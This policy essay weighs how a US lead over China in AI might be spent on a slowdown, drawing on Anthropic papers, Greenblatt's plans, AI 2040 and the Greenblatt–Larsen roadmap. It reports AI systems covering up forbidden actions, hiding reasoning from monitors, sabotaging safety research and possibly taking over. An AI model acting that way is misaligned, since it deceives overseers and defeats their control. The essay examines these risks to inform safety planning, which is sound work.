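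A law could remove the problem by slowing every American company at once. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says Amodei wants the government to be able to halt advanced AI development temporarily. In June he had asked only for government power over deployment.

Amodei still opposes a longer stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely. This is a kind of stopping condition, but it doesn't depend on the size of a lead. He doesn't describe what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

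### Interpretability at the end of 2026

Interpretability research has advanced since Amodei set out his plan in 2025, but for two of the leading teams, their most ambitious aim is no longer the main focus. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a model's mechanisms in full. It would instead work on problems that directly affected safety and measure its progress by experiment.

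Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, writes that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. A full understanding had proved difficult to reach, and the team now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

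Some of the reasons are urgent. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers were well placed to find out. The usual method, reading a model's written reasoning, was also becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. This was already making it harder to keep to the red line Aschenbrenner suggested, that a model's reasoning must stay readable.

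With the newer tools, researchers can translate some of a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic uses monitors based on this method on models that customers use. But Lindsey's team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

So the MRI did not yet work in December 2026, and how far away it was depends on which of Amodei's descriptions one uses. At the start of the 2025 essay he wrote of a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. Anthropic has moved away from that goal, and a pause that had to last until somebody reached it might never end. Later in the essay he asked only that the scan find most problems reliably. A tool can do that without explaining everything, much as a doctor can recognise a tumour without understanding every cell around it. Lindsey's change of direction may bring this second goal closer, because the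 team is now working on detecting actual misbehaviour. But less than a month remained if "by 2027" is read strictly.

A leader that meant to pause until the MRI worked would have to choose between these standards before it started. Otherwise it would be choosing while its rival caught up, and the pressure to declare the easier standard met would grow every month. It would also need to repeat the test. A pause helps researchers because the model they are studying stops changing, but a scan that works on that model may fail on its successor, especially if more of the successor's reasoning is hidden. Every large advance after the pause could therefore require another delay, as in Aschenbrenner's plan.

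The change of priorities also makes less sense if a long pause is expected. Research that pays off in six to 18 months suits a company that expects powerful AI soon and doesn't expect anyone to wait for a deeper understanding. If a government had promised researchers two years without more capable models, some of the slower work would be worth resuming. Nobody had made that promise, so the teams had to choose their projects as if the slowdown might never come.

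Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even two years would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland and Amodei disagree partly because Lifland wants high confidence that superintelligent AI is aligned, while the MRI of 2025 only had to find most of the problems in the first powerful systems. A developer that met Amodei's standard could still be years from meeting Lifland's.

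Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American developers would resume work, even if no one had a working MRI for AI models, and go as slowly as they could without losing.

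## Anthropic's 12 to 24 months by 2028

In 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed spending part of a one- or two-year lead on understanding models. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, calls for a lead of the same length and explains how to get it, but doesn't propose spending any of it.

Anthropic expects AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a data center" to arrive by 2028. It thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in the capabilities of the best models if they act quickly. It doesn't explain how it reached this figure or name the tests that would measure the lead. Anthropic published the paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing no coincidence.

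### How Anthropic would get the lead

American and allied companies make the best AI chips, and export controls keep many of those chips out of China. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to their talent and to gaps in American policy. Smugglers bring in restricted chips, and federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Some Chinese companies reportedly train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chinese developers also distil American models. In February 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of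 using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Anthropic therefore asks for tighter controls, more money to enforce them, and action against distillation, including a law that makes clear it is illegal. It also wants the government to promote American AI abroad. Such promotion could win markets and allies but would do little to change how many months a Chinese developer needs to match the best American model.

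Stopping distillation might be enough by itself to produce a lead of that size. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said on a Stanford podcast later in 2026 that without distillation the United States would probably be about 18 months ahead, two to three times the lead he believed it had (Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*). He also said that distillation doesn't take a follower all the way to the frontier. If so, distillation alone could bring China close to a leader that had paused, but not past it.

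In written answers published by U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic estimated that DeepSeek's R1 model had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six in January 2025. By that estimate, the United States already had a lead in the 12-to-24-month range at the end of 2024, and American companies didn't slow down. They had less reason to then, because their models were much weaker.

The R1 episode is a bigger problem for the idea of locking in a lead. That one release cut the lead by 12 months, the low end of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. A country that had used seven months of an 18-month lead for safety work when R1 appeared would have been a month behind.

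### Two versions of 2028

In Anthropic's favourable scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. American developers release models that are suddenly much more capable, and China can't match them until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies.

In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up for the gap by deploying them faster. Chinese military hackers break into more critical infrastructure abroad. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer models that are slightly worse but cheaper.

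Neither scenario covers a lead of eight or ten months, so an official who expects a lead of that size can't tell which future to prepare for. Aschenbrenner's figures have a similar gap. Anthropic doesn't describe a future in which the United States gets far ahead and then slows down.

Even a 24-month lead might not look like enough, because it would be a lead only in the capability of models. Anthropic treats capability as one of four parts of the competition, along with adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic change that AI brings. It considers capability the most important part, but thinks China could overcome a deficit in it by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply, so an American government with models 18 months ahead could still believe it was losing.

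### What the lead is for

Anthropic gives four purposes for the lead that bear on safety and governance:

- Time to set rules. Democracies would have "critical breathing room" to settle the rules and norms for frontier AI before China had similar systems.
- Leverage over Beijing. The United States could encourage China to cooperate on AI governance, trade and strategic competition.
- Better safety talks. Anthropic supports dialogue with Chinese experts and thinks it has the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage in capability.
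- Less pressure to skip safety measures. Anthropic expects companies and governments to be more careful when the race isn't close.

It also expects the lead to improve cyber defence and deter aggression.

Most of these benefits come from having a lead, and they shrink if the leader lets China catch up. A government that valued its leverage over Beijing would see each month of a slowdown as lost bargaining power. The lead would relieve the pressure to rush only while China stayed well behind. Rule-making is different because it needs time. But in the favourable scenario, that time comes from holding China back, and American companies keep releasing better models while democracies write the rules.

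### No statement that the leader would slow down

Anthropic never says in the paper that the leader would slow down. It doesn't specify what size of lead or what evidence would trigger a slowdown. It proposes slowing AI progress only in China, by limiting China's computing power.

Anthropic comes closest to a commitment when it states its aim of a "safe, near-term lead", but it doesn't explain what would make a lead safe. It also predicts that companies and governments would be under less pressure if China were further behind, and so would find precautions easier to take. They could take all of those precautions and still develop AI at full speed, for instance by testing each model thoroughly while training the next one.

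Anthropic did discuss slowing down a few weeks later, in *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The company expected that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, a condition that depends on rivals' conduct rather than the size of a lead.

### Why it matters that the lead is still growing

In the favourable scenario, transformative AI has already arrived by 2028 and American models are ahead "and the lead is growing". Amodei's 2025 plan put the slowdown just before transformative AI arrives, so democracies that followed it would already have used up part of their lead by 2028.

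However, the American lead could grow even if American developers slowed down, because export controls might slow China more. Suppose Chinese developers progress at half of full American speed and need 12 months to match the current best American model. The lead a year later would then depend on how fast American developers progress during that year.

| American speed during the year | Lead at the end of the year |
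|---|---|
| Full speed | 24 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 18 months |
| Half speed | 12 months |
| Quarter speed | 6 months |
| Complete stop | none |

At three-quarters speed, American developers would give up six months of extra lead but keep the original 12 months and still finish further ahead than they started. This would be a good way to combine a lead with caution, but Anthropic doesn't suggest it. It attributes the growing lead to China's chip shortage and to rising chip production in the United States and allied countries. It also imagines American models making sudden leaps in 2028, which would be odd during a deliberate slowdown.

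A growing lead also gives officials a reason to delay slowing down. If another year at full speed would turn a 12-month lead into a 24-month one, they can argue that slowing down next year would be safer, and they can make the same argument every year that the lead grows. A rule could prevent this by setting the lead size at which they must slow down. Anthropic's range can't serve that purpose as written, because the company wants democracies to "build and maintain" their lead.

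### A contest without a finish line

Anthropic dislikes calling the competition a race, because the word can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects a continuing contest in which neither side wins permanently.

If that is right, a government that waits for victory before slowing down will never slow down. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States offer China a deal once a decisive American win was clear. The condition for slowing down would have to be something that can happen, such as the lead reaching ten months.

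The closest thing to an end point in the paper is the "transition to transformative AI". Anthropic hopes the lead will secure an international order led by democracies through that transition. But in the paper's favourable scenario, transformative AI has already reached industries such as finance and healthcare, and the United States is still extending its lead.

The lack of a finish line could also make a slowdown easier to accept, because a country that lost six months could win them back later. But Anthropic thinks that computing power produces better algorithms and that better models help to build their successors, so months lost early could be hard to recover. A country that slows down still keeps its chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stronger controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, which would help it make up the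 lost time.

### Ding's objections

About two weeks after the paper came out, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, published a critique titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* in his newsletter, ChinAI. Ding questions seven of Anthropic's assumptions and compares its confidence to religious dogma. Among other things, he objects that the paper presents only two scenarios.

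Ding points out that the decisive period keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and in May 2026 Anthropic wrote about 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says that throughout that time he has heard AGI was two years away.

The forecast has moved less than this suggests. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic wrote that such systems might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, a range that includes 2028. Progress also picked up after Ding wrote. In September, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. But even if 2028 turns out to be right, the moving date makes it hard to use a lead to slow down, because officials who always believe the decisive years are just ahead will keep building their lead instead.

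Ding also doubts that a lead in models turns quickly into national power. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He expects organisations to need time to adapt to AI too, even if AI speeds up its own development. He cites three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work.

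Ding uses slow diffusion to argue against export controls. If AI takes a decade to affect national power, the controls bring less benefit and have more time to backfire by pushing China to build its own advanced chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its major chip programmes years before the controls and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind.

Slow diffusion would also mean that a country loses less by using its lead to slow down. If an army needs ten years to adopt a new technology, a six-month delay in building better models makes little difference to it. Ding adds that China spreads new technology more slowly than the United States does, and that its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. The United States might then stay ahead in practice with a much smaller lead in models than Anthropic wants.

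The historical comparison is weakest for hacking, because a government can use a model that finds software flaws without reorganising its army. Anthropic reports that after Firefox's developers got access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, they fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as in an average month of 2025. Ding replies that the same exercise showed many of the developers' systems were already fairly well protected, and he isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. Chhabra told the Stanford podcast that even six to nine months of superior hacking ability "really matters". A ChinAI reader also complained that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself, in which case the comparison with electricity would be least useful.

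In a footnote, Ding questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which adding competitors can either increase or reduce the danger. That finding is about the number of competitors, not the size of a lead, so it supports him only weakly. The experiment in which trailing players took more risks supports him better.

Some of Anthropic's own evidence also supports him. American government testers found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. Chhabra said that once models pass certain levels of capability, Chinese systems become a concern even if the gap stays the same. A Chinese model 18 months behind in 2028 could be far more dangerous than anything available in 2026. The lead would give democracies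 18 months to prepare for it but wouldn't make it safer.

### Whether a lead helps talks with China

Ding welcomes Anthropic's interest in safety talks but thinks tighter chip controls will undermine them. He is especially concerned about on-chip verification, which uses features of the chips to check how a developer is using them. Such checks could help enforce an agreement, but they would be harder to arrange if the controls had led China to use chips it designed itself. Ding accepts that the controls might be worthwhile despite this drawback and asks Anthropic to acknowledge it.

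The two governments didn't need a 12-month gap to start talking. On May 22, eight days after the paper came out, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China and the United States had launched a dialogue on AI and that Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic. Starting a dialogue is much easier than agreeing on limits, and Anthropic claims only that a large lead improves the prospects, so the talks don't refute its claim.

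Trying to get the lead has caused resentment in China. Reporters for the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that Anthropic had advised Washington to get tougher instead of calling for cooperation. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he again asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing dismissed his plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

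These reactions show the drawbacks of pursuing a lead, while Anthropic's claim is about how China would behave once the lead existed. Bauschard asks how China would respond to an overwhelming American advantage, and Anthropic assumes that China would be deterred and more willing to cooperate. Aschenbrenner feared that a country about to fall permanently behind might attack its rival's data centres. Anthropic could have tested its assumption against the period just before R1 appeared, when the United States was 18 months ahead by the estimate the company gave Congress. It doesn't discuss whether talks with China went any better then.

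## Plans that match each lead size to a point at which to pause

Anthropic's policy paper explains how to gain a lead but not whether the leader would ever slow down. Some AI safety researchers start from a lead of a given size and work out what to do with the months it provides. They would prefer an agreement with China that made a lead unnecessary, and they aren't campaigning to keep the United States ahead. They also plan for a lead because they doubt the agreement will happen.

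### From ten years to almost nothing

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, ranks plans by how much political will they require (*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, 2025). By misalignment risk he means the danger that AI systems will pursue aims their developers never intended and, in the worst case, take control from people. More political will to prevent this means more time for safety work.

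| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Run a concentrated safety effort |
| C | One leading company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then quickly hand over to AI systems, even if the methods are rough |
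| D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | Almost none | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |

Greenblatt adds a Plan E for a world where hardly anyone is trying and the best option is to build political will. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

The leads that Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic hope for all match Plan B. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare's podcast in August 2026 that American companies were about six months ahead of China. A lead that short matches Plan C, and people would have to rely on AI systems to finish the safety work much sooner.

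Greenblatt concludes that people working on AI risk should mainly try to improve Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This is a judgement about where extra work would help, not a preference for those plans. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt calls a later version of Plan A the best plan anyone has written up, though he thinks it is unlikely to happen.

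### The agreement they would prefer

That later version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt wrote with Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and two others. It is a year-by-year story in which governments carry out Plan A. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction, in their announcement. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

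The first of the story's two pauses begins in 2029, when China accepts an American proposal and both countries stop training new models (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). Inspectors then check each side's data centres. Research restarts in 2030, after each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. The second pause comes in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. It gives people and the AI systems themselves time to work on alignment. If they don't solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the podcast 80,000 Hours.

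Neither pause depends on the size of a lead. Plan A gives up the American lead by making AI research public so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) thinks this is one reason China might agree, since it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement.

Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives several reasons for not taking much longer than a decade:

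- The agreement could collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last American–Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons expired in 2026.
- Either country could hide some chips. Alexander says inspectors might miss 1.5% of them, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with that many.
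- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Eventually somebody could train a dangerous system on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

The ten years are therefore an estimate of how long the agreement could safely last, not of how long alignment will take. Nobody knows whether alignment will take less than ten years.

*AI 2040* also addresses Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout, in which one country abandons a treaty and races ahead. Each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal failed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times as fast. If the deal failed and neither country could destroy the other's new data centres, the race could resume at a much faster pace than before.

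The AI Futures Project also takes seriously a complete shutdown of frontier development, which it calls Plan S. In a discussion of the scenario, one author wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A" (AI Futures Project). Kokotajlo's one possible regret about the scenario is that nothing important happens until China agrees to a deal. He now thinks the United States is more likely to get a deal if it regulates its own companies first.

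### What a few months might be worth

Five *AI 2040* authors gave odds for each plan, and none gave Plan A more than 15%. Lifland also estimated how well each plan would work if someone attempted it from early 2029. The table uses his median estimates, as Hamamoto reports them. Takeoff here means the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that can take over.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
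|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and spend the lead on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation, with measures such as export controls | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

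Lifland has very little confidence in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Greenblatt was more hopeful about Plan A in 2025, when he estimated the takeover risk at 7%, compared with the 28% that Lifland's figure implies.

Plan C makes the takeoff only about five weeks longer than Plan D does, yet it raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Plan B adds another one or two years but only ten more points. If Lifland is roughly right, the leader's willingness to use a small lead matters more than having a large one. But the plans differ in more than the length of the takeoff. A racing company in Plan D might spend as little as 1% of its resources on safety, and Plan B brings a high risk of war.

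The length of the slowdown is also uncertain. Kokotajlo described Plan C to Lawfare as going a few months slower than maximum speed, while Lifland's median is little more than one month. Lifland's figure covers many ways of attempting the plan, in some of which the company may use very little of its lead.

Kokotajlo's mildest version of Plan B is very strict export controls, and stronger versions add cyberattacks and then military strikes. The authors have mixed feelings about the plan because a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. It would then have a bigger lead, a more hostile rival and no extra safety.

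### The pause in the roadmap

The most precise stopping rule is in Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040*. They call the roadmap a very rough draft, and it is mainly for a company in the position of Plan C, with a lead of 1 to 12 months over its nearest competitor, whether American or foreign. They assume the company's leaders are responsible enough to slow down for several months, but still inclined to take large risks to win.

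The plan has four phases:

1. Preparation. This lasts until AI triples the work that AI researchers can do, or can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job.
2. Development continues. AI systems are now very useful for safety research, but also capable enough to cause serious trouble if they are scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing aims of their own.
3. The pause. The company stops making its AI more capable in general and spends most of its lead on making it trustworthy and good at safety research.
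4. The handover. AI systems take over the management of AI development, including the work of building and aligning their successors.

The third phase starts when an AI is capable enough that the handover would work if it were also aligned. At a minimum, it must be able to automate AI research and ongoing technical safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen call this threshold Min-H, short for "minimum handoff". A model can reach it while badly misaligned, and the pause is supposed to fix the misalignment.

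This is a capability trigger, but it would be hard to know when a model had reached the threshold. Larsen's 80% range for how much AI would be speeding up AI research at that point is 5 to 100 times, so two managers could use the same definition and stop at very different levels of capability.

### Why the pause comes so late

A company with only a few months to spend wants to do as much safety work as possible in each one. More capable AI can do more of that work and lets researchers study systems closer to the ones that worry them. Greenblatt and Larsen also seem to assume that the danger before the threshold is fairly low compared with the danger after it.

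One of Greenblatt's estimates suggests that a pause could produce more safety work if it starts later, when AI speeds up research more. He expects AI to speed up safety research less than AI research in general, because safety work is harder to check and researchers are less sure how to do it. If AI multiplies the work of AI researchers by *a*, he estimates that it multiplies the work of safety researchers by *a* to the power of 0.6. When *a* is 3, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast, so a six-month pause produces about 12 months of ordinary safety work. When *a* is 15, it goes about 5.1 times as fast, and the same pause produces about 30 months of work.

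This advantage depends on the AI doing honest work. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that a misaligned AI would secretly alter future models to suit its own aims, and second most that it would sabotage safety research. Either could happen before the pause begins, so the company might reach the threshold with what looked like 30 months of progress, some of it worthless or harmful. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of this early risk because they think the company will need the time more at the threshold.

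The rule could also delay the pause when AI is bad at safety research. Some of that research is conceptual, with answers that are hard to check. If AI systems were excellent programmers but poor at conceptual work, they wouldn't qualify for the handover, and the company would keep making them more capable even though they might already be greatly speeding up AI research. Greenblatt and Larsen allow narrow training to improve the missing skills, which might avoid some of this delay.

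### When to stop earlier or later

A company with a large lead can pause earlier. Suppose it needs six months at the threshold and wants to keep two in reserve. A 12-month lead would leave four months for an earlier pause, while an eight-month lead would leave none. Greenblatt and Larsen think a lead long enough for an earlier pause is fairly unlikely in Plan C.

Greenblatt and Larsen give two other reasons to slow down before the threshold. First, the company may find that its methods for controlling AI stop working before then. Continuing would then bring a substantial risk of a takeover, though they think it is probably safer overall to accept some of that risk and save the time for preparing the handover. Second, the company's security may be so poor that China's progress comes mostly from stolen models and algorithms. Slowing down early would then use up little of the lead, because China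 would slow too.

In three other cases, they would go past the threshold before handing over. In the first, researchers have an alignment method they trust for more capable systems and still have work to do. In the second, the company wants to use AI for something other than a handover, such as gaining a military advantage that provides more time. In the third, a safety team has no power to stop development and can only use whatever models the company builds.

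Evidence of danger would not automatically cause a pause. If the company caught its AI scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen would want it to reconsider how it uses the system, tell the public, and use the evidence to push for an agreement like Plan A. But they also want safety teams to prepare for a world in which companies keep using models that they repeatedly catch misbehaving. This makes the plan more realistic about how companies behave, but outsiders can rely on it less as a promise.

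### Handing over with months to spare

The pause uses most of the lead but leaves some for the AI systems, which still have to build safe successors after the handover while competitors catch up. None of their options for handling the competitors is easy. They could share a low-overhead alignment method and hope that the competitors use it, or try to stay ahead. Otherwise they would have to stop the competitors through regulation or sabotage.

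Greenblatt and Larsen recommend handing control to AI systems at the threshold because the systems would by then be better than people at managing an intelligence explosion, partly since they would work much faster. They expect real companies to keep increasing capability past the point where they should pause, and to delay a formal handover too long because people want to stay involved. Control would then pass to the AI systems gradually, as people lost track of what was happening.

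In 2024 Greenblatt had hoped for much more time. He complained that a safety plan by a researcher at Anthropic lacked a clear exit plan, and offered his own. People would build AI good enough to replace the best human experts and trustworthy enough to make important decisions. Those systems would then have more than three years before competition forced anyone to build substantially superhuman AI. They could decide how to use that time, and might look for ways to get more. He wanted the whole dangerous period to last 5 to 10 years.

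A company that followed the 2026 roadmap with a 12-month lead and paused for nine months would leave its AI systems three months, a twelfth of the minimum Greenblatt wanted. The 2024 comment describes the amount of time he would aim for, while the roadmap is for a company that can't get that much, so the difference doesn't mean he changed his mind about how much is needed.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their plan. Lifland similarly estimates a 40% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan C. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. Greenblatt and Larsen's plan has the company go ahead in some situations despite a substantial risk, because they consider the dangers from outside the company greater. They also want the AI systems to do some work on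 gaining more time, for example by developing better ways to verify an agreement with China.

### The two-month lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), shows how a company might use a very small lead to slow down. An American company automates AI research in 2027, and its leaders must choose between slowing down and racing on, with a Chinese rival reportedly two months behind. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company races on and AI kills everyone, and another in which it slows down and people survive.

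Aschenbrenner thought a two-month lead left no margin for safety, and it is also the smallest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C. The happier ending of *AI 2027* is not strong evidence that two months can be enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed to predict accurately. They finished the race ending first, then added the second to show a more hopeful way things could go from roughly the same starting point.

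Mowshowitz compares the slowdown ending to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. He thinks the AI Futures Project made it turn out well to show that success was possible in theory. The project doesn't present it as a good result either. In *AI 2040*, it describes the two outcomes it had predicted as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The agreement it recommends doesn't require a lead.

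### The roadmap as a complete rule

The roadmap covers all six parts of a complete rule for spending a lead, some of them only loosely:

- How to measure the lead. The company estimates how many months it has before a competitor overtakes it. Greenblatt and Larsen don't specify a test. Because American competitors count, a company may have much less time than the country does.
- How large the lead must be. The plan is for leads of 1 to 12 months. Within that range, a larger lead allows a longer or earlier pause, but no particular size triggers one.
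- What triggers the slowdown. The company pauses when its AI could take over AI research and technical safety research, provided it were aligned.
- Who decides. The company's leaders do. The same plan could serve a government that was willing to regulate every American company as strictly as it could without losing to China.
- How much to spend and how much to keep. The company spends most of the lead and keeps some for the period after the handover. Greenblatt and Larsen don't give a fraction.
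- What permits resumption. Development continues under the management of AI systems once the company judges them trustworthy. A competitor that is about to overtake can force an earlier decision.

Suppose a company believes it is eight months ahead when its best model reaches the threshold. Its leaders decide to pause for six months and keep two in reserve. Four months later, they learn that the competitor was only six months behind when the pause began, so only the two-month reserve is left. In the same week, researchers discover that the model has been sabotaging their safety experiments.

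Under the roadmap, a closer competitor is a reason for a shorter pause, and evidence of scheming is a reason for a longer one. Greenblatt and Larsen treat this as a trade-off and don't say which should take priority. The company could hand over to a model it has just caught cheating, go back to building more capable models under human management, or use the reserve and hope to fix the problem in two months.

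The company could also stay paused and let the competitor pass it, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self-immolation". It would put all its resources into safety, offer the results to whoever was now in front, and show governments that it took the danger seriously enough to give up its lead. They doubt that a chief executive would allow this, and the new leader might ignore the research. But they think it quite plausible that the decision would look obviously right in hindsight.

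## When companies say they would stop

Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their roadmap for a company whose leaders will stop even when a competitor is only months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have each put in writing when they would stop, and each has since withdrawn or rewritten its promise. Both companies were considering all their competitors, including American ones, so the lead that matters here is a company's lead over its nearest competitor.

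### The promise to stand aside

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

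When a follower stops, the leader gains time. Suppose the careful project is three months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI stops, the nearest rival is nine months behind, so the project can delay for six months, which would otherwise have put it behind OpenAI.

The promise didn't apply if OpenAI itself was ahead, or if the project closest to success was careless. OpenAI would also have judged for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed, and it had reasons to be hard to convince. It wrote in the same document that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society.

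In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that dropped its promise to step aside, Euronews (2026) reports. On his personal blog that month, Sam Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. The Charter had assumed nearly the reverse, that one trustworthy project might build AGI first with its rivals' help.

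A month later, Anthropic published its forecast for 2028. Anyone who believed it and thought the company careful enough could have argued that the two-year trigger was close.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic made a broader promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes this as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. Under this commitment, development stops when the safeguards are inadequate for a model's abilities and resumes when they are adequate, regardless of what competitors do.

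The promise depended on Anthropic recognising when a model was dangerous enough to trigger it, which became harder. In October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was still far enough from each danger threshold. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing its latest round three days late. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

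Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company doesn't promise to follow those recommendations on its own. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

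GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second reason, unrelated to falling behind. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to take very burdensome measures or even pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which could mislead the public about the risk.

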